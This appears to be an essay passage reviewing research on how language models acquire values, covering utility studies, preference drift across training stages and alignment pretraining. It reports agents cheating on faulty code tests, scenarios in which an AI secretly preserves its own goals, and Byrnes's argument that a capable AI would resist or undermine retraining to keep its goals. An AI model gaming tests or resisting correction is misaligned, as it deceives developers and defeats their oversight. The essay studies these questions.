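Byrnes is working on giving AI systems rewards that resemble human sympathy and the desire for approval, but nobody yet knows how to write the code. In notes from 2026, he warns that a system with sympathy reward alone might maximise pleasure by strapping everyone to a table and giving them heroin. Approval reward should push against this, but both rewards might work differently in a machine that doesn't grow up in a human body or at human speed. Its sympathy might also exclude people, or extend so widely that it spends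 resources on the welfare of teddy bears.

Language models complicate the argument because they learn mainly from text by people who have these drives. Byrnes isn't surprised that the models often behave as if they had approval reward too. He doesn't know whether this will last as they become more capable, and he expects the systems that worry him most to be a different kind of AI.

### One ranking or thousands of values

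An early study of a trained network supported the fine-grained account. In 2023, Turner and colleagues examined a network that steered a mouse through mazes towards cheese. During training, the cheese had always been near the top right corner. When it was somewhere else, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. Training with one reward had produced at least two goals, and the maze affected which one the mouse followed. This evidence is limited because the network was tiny and learned nothing from text.

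For language models, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, found evidence for the coarse account. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They then asked 23 models which of two outcomes they preferred, over and over with different pairs. To allow for inconsistent answers, they gave each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², so that

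P(model picks x over y) = Φ( (μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²) ),

where Φ converts a distance on the bell curve into a probability. If x has an average of 1.0, y has an average of 0.4 and both have a variance of 0.18, the model should pick x about 84% of the time.

Mazeika and colleagues found that the larger a model was, the better a single set of utilities predicted choices they had not used to fit those utilities. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of preferences were circular (preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A). These models also valued gambles at roughly the average utility of the possible outcomes. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, they named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. Larger models' utilities were also more similar to one another, perhaps because developers train them on much of the same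 text.

Some of the utilities were alarming. The researchers fitted a curve to how much GPT-4o valued saving different numbers of people and calculated that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. A critic reran parts of this experiment and found that the figure depended heavily on the wording. The original options mentioned only the people who would be saved, and the critic's version added that the people in the other option would die.

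| GPT-4o's exchange rate, in the critic's runs | Original wording | Wording that also states who dies |
|---|---|---|
| **American lives per Japanese life** | 6.2 | 1.7 |
| **Christian lives per atheist life** | 5.9 | 1.4 |

The critic suggested that the model was treating the options as news. A person's recovery from malaria in Nigeria is good news. The same news from the United States is less welcome, because it might mean that malaria has started to spread there. A model could therefore prefer the news from Nigeria without valuing Nigerians more than Americans.

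The paper's first author replied that the questions were meant to be about states of the world, and that a question spelling out who dies describes a different state. But he agreed that the models have no single utility function, and said that letting them reason before answering brought the exchange rates much closer to one. So a utility function can fit a model's answers very well within one style of question and still predict its answers poorly in another. Human choices in the supermarket and in token tasks raised a similar problem.

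Newer models also contradict themselves when the form of the question changes. *LLMs Choose the Safer Gamble Yet Price the Riskier One* describes 25,920 queries to four models from 2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. In one example, a business can call a customer who offers an 80% chance of a $300 job or one who offers a 20% chance of a $1,400 job. The models tended to recommend the safer customer, but put a higher price on the riskier one when asked what each lead was worth. No single utility function is consistent with both answers, though people make the same reversal. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) also finds inconsistency when a model reads someone's description of what they like and estimates how much they would value various options. This matters for anyone who hopes to use a language model to fill in a person's utility function.

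### Whether a ranking influences anything else

Even a perfectly consistent ranking might have no effect outside the questionnaire. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this with seven models. One set of utilities predicted about 94% of held-out choices, so the models did have rankings. They then asked each model to write a competition entry, which could be an essay, a grant summary, a report on a technical failure or a translation, and told it that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won. Other language models judged pairs of entries without knowing what the sponsor had promised.

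| Difference between the two prompts | How often judges preferred the entry from the first prompt |
|---|---|
| An outcome the model had ranked high, against one it had ranked low | 51.2% |
| A plea to do well, against no plea | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class essayist", against "a skilled essayist" | 61.2% |
| A harmful outcome, against no outcome | 40.5% |

The models could clearly produce better or worse work, but they did no better for outcomes they had ranked highly. The rankings could still matter in some cases. The models may have treated the sponsor as fictional, and a person who would rather save ten strangers than five might not write a better essay for the ten either.

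The quality of the models' work fell only when Zhou and Ackerman chose harmful causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid. If training had given the models one utility function that guided everything they did, the high-ranked outcomes should have affected quality too. The results fit better with the view that training made the models averse to requests that look harmful, but gave them no comparable tendency to work harder for a favourite country or policy.

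In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) studied ordinary conversations instead of questionnaires. They started with 700,000 that people had with Anthropic's model Claude during one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 that called for some judgement. Another copy of Claude then labelled the values that seemed to guide each response. If a user complained about their role at work and Claude suggested ways to reshape it, the label might be "personal agency".

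The labels included 3,307 different values. Five of them (helpfulness, professionalism, transparency, clarity and thoroughness) made up nearly 24% of all occurrences and were among the least dependent on the topic. Three-quarters of the values each appeared less than 0.04% of the time, and many of these were specific to a context. "Healthy boundaries" was most typical of advice about relationships, and "historical accuracy" of questions about controversial events.

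Claude appears to have a few general values and a very long list of small ones, though the length of the list depends on the labelling. Huang and colleagues also grouped the same labels into 266 clusters, then 26, then 5. They count "patient autonomy" and "learner autonomy" separately, although both might come from a single respect for autonomy that shows up in medicine and in teaching. Schwartz could likewise divide his circle into ten values or nineteen. To tell whether Claude has one value here or two, we would need to know whether something that changed its respect for patients' choices would also change its respect for students' choices, which the labels don't show.

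The values Claude expresses also depend on the conversation. Claude expressed the same value as the user in 20.1% of cases when it supported the user's values, compared with 1.2% when it strongly resisted them. Some of the thousands of values it expressed may therefore be its users' values.

### A single sentence that changes behaviour

A stricter experiment keeps the task the same and changes one feature of the situation. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), Sumer Vaid gave AI agents programming problems in which one of the code tests was faulty. An agent could act honestly by submitting correct code that failed this test or by reporting the fault, or it could cheat by writing code to pass the test, which the instructions forbade.

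Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams that shared a record of everyone's submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team's instructions, which stated that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When he gave lone agents this sentence and an empty record, 30 out of 68 cheated. Seeing a teammate cheat had an even larger effect. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, and seeing it rejected instead did little to reduce cheating.

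This is easy to explain on a fine-grained account, because the sentence and the teammate are features of the situation that could activate different tendencies. A defender of the coarse account could answer that the agents always cared most about getting their code accepted, and only learned from the sentence how to do it. If so, an agent that saw a teammate's cheat rejected should have become more honest. Rejection had only a weak effect, which suggests that the example itself made cheating more likely, whether or not the cheat succeeded.

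Nobody retrained these agents between the two conditions. A model can go from mostly honest to mostly dishonest without any change to its parameters, so someone who tests it alone may learn little about how it will behave in a team.

### Which stage of training matters

Developers usually train a language model in stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection, much of it from the internet. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate examples of good responses. Finally, in preference training, it learns from comparisons between responses. If the early-fixing account applied to models, the first stages would set their values and later stages would change them little.

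Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, varied the discussion of AI in models' pretraining text. They trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each on about 550 billion pieces of text. One model was trained on ordinary text, and another on text with most discussion of AI removed. For the last two, they added invented articles, stories and lectures, which made up about 1% of the text. AI systems behaved badly in the material added for one model and well in the material added for the other.

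They then gave each model thousands of scenarios with two possible actions. In one, an AI is designing its successor and can either follow its developers' goals or secretly preserve its own. The invented documents covered situations like some of the scenarios but not the others.

| What the model read about AI | Bad choices in scenarios the documents covered | Bad choices in other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
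| **Ordinary text** | 45% | 40% |
| **Very little** | 31% | 22% |
| **Extra documents about AI behaving badly** | 51% | 40% |
| **Extra documents about AI behaving well** | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a large effect, which carried over to scenarios that the documents hadn't covered. The effect of the bad examples is harder to interpret, because a model that picked at random would make the bad choice half the time. The rise in bad choices from 45% to 51% might therefore reflect confusion as much as bad values.

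The influence of the good examples also lasted. After identical fine-tuning and preference training, and when instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples made bad choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. But the model trained on text about AI behaving badly also ended up better than the ordinary one. Early exposure to bad behaviour may have made that behaviour easier to identify and remove in later training. This result does not fit easily with a simple version of the early-fixing account, in which a bad start should have lasting bad effects.

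The documents also worked when added late. Models trained on them only in the last 1% of the training before fine-tuning, with about a tenth as many documents, made bad choices 15.2% of the time after all later training, compared with 13.2% for models trained on them throughout. Tice and colleagues caution that their models were small, that choosing between two written options is a simple test, and that they didn't try the longer reinforcement learning that leading developers now use.

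In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed the later stages more closely. They repeatedly asked four Llama and Qwen models 550 questions on 11 topics, including immigration and abortion, during training. Another model classified each answer as supporting, opposing or neutral. "Value" here means the average stance on a topic, which is closer to an opinion than to one of Schwartz's values.

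Fine-tuning changed these stances quickly. When one Llama model was trained on a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, the probability of a neutral answer about immigration rose by 0.38 and nearly peaked within the first 9% of fine-tuning. With a different collection, mostly of simple tasks, neutrality hardly changed and support rose by 0.15. The first collection was mostly neutral on the topics and the second mostly supportive, so the models seem to have picked up stances from data meant only to teach them to follow instructions.

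Preference training then changed much less. Bhatia and colleagues called its effect "minimal", which is a little strong, since in one comparison support for action on climate change still rose by 0.20 to 0.27 under two of the three methods. They suspected that the usual data had little effect because the better and worse responses in each pair mostly differed in style and took the same stance. So they made a new set of 9,453 prompts, each with one response for a position and one against it.

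With these data, the method made a great difference. Training a Llama model to favour support for immigration shifted its stance by 0.53 under one method, by 0.15 under another and not at all under a third. The third method, PPO, maximises

average reward − β × (distance from the fine-tuned model),

where the distance measures how much the model's responses have changed. The larger β is, the more reward a new stance has to bring before it is worth adopting. Its stances stayed put because the developers had set a price on changing them, and with a smaller β they moved more.

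Fine-tuning seems to matter at a much larger scale too. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* compares two Gemini models that had only pretraining and supervised fine-tuning with their released versions. Each model behaved much like its released version on tests of harmful requests, moral dilemmas and cheating at programming. The team had expected them to differ, and doesn't claim the result applies to other companies' models.

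Developers can't fully control a model's values even when they know which stage of training shapes them. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail*, the same team reports that removing examples of an unwanted trait from the fine-tuning data often works surprisingly poorly. Adding a trait worked better in *Synthetic Document Finetuning for Instilling Positive Traits*, which describes training Gemini 3 Flash first on documents about how Gemini has the chosen values and then on conversations that demonstrate them. The conversations made the model keep to those values in unfamiliar situations.

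### Where the comparison with childhood holds

The early stages of a model's training seem to set much of what follows, and the later ones usually make smaller changes, which makes pretraining look like childhood and preference training like adult life. But the contrasting data suggest that the models' stances ordinarily stayed steady largely because nothing in their later training pushed against them. Continuous learning explains adults' steady values in the same way.

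The experiment also resembles the lottery for refugee families, since someone other than the learner chose the new surroundings. Some models changed a lot and others didn't, depending on the training method. Developers therefore partly decide whether a model's values are fixed early, which leaves open whether human values are.

Models also allow a much-needed test of shard theory, because developers can record everything a model learns from, change one part of it and train another copy. They can also give different models the same experience, which a dog and a child in the same house never quite have. The Llama and Qwen models drifted in similar ways when trained on the same data, which suggests that experience mattered more than the differences between them. But the models have similar designs, so this is weak evidence about learners as different as dogs and children.

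### Where it fails

A baby gets rewards from the first day, long before she has plans or a concept of fairness, whereas a language model usually gets its first rewards only after learning to predict a vast amount of text, including arguments about fairness and confessions by murderers. This weakens Turner's argument about the baby and the juice, which relies on the baby having no concept of reward. A language model has already read about rewards, tests and graders. If it solves a problem while working out what the grader will accept, the reward could strengthen that way of thinking. Vaid's experiment doesn't show that this happened to his agents, but they responded to one sentence about acceptance as one would expect if it had.

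The reversal also limits what we can learn from language models about the argument between Byrnes and the shard theorists. Much of the models' good behaviour seems to come from imitating text and example responses, so it isn't evidence that simple rewards produce concern for others. A better test would train systems by reward in a simulated society, without any human text, and reward only some of them for the apparent happiness of others. If the rest also came to help others when they gained nothing by it, Pope and Turner's hope would look much more plausible.

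Also unlike people, most systems stop learning when their developers release them. A model can respond to new information, as Vaid's agents did, but a new copy that hasn't seen the shared record starts from the same parameters. In that sense, its values are more firmly fixed than anyone claims people's values are. They change mainly when the developers train a new version, much as a country's opinions can change when a new generation replaces an old one.

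Developers write the program that gives a model its rewards, whereas parents control few of a child's rewards. Developers can still reward the wrong thing by mistake, for example by using a faulty test that accepts bad code.

Finally, people are usually relaxed about their values changing. Byrnes attributes this to approval reward, because people want to become whatever their friends and heroes would admire, and that often includes being open to change. He expects a capable AI system without such a reward to protect its goals. A system with the goal of curing cancer has a reason to keep that goal, because it would do less towards a cure without it.

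Mazeika and colleagues found a possible early sign of this in their questionnaire, where larger models' answers were less accepting of futures in which their strongest preferences had reversed. The researchers add that this doesn't show present models resisting changes to their values, and Zhou and Ackerman found only a weak link between such answers and behaviour in their experiment. If Byrnes is right, though, a sufficiently capable system could make its values permanent early on by avoiding or undermining further training, even if its learning method would have allowed them to change.
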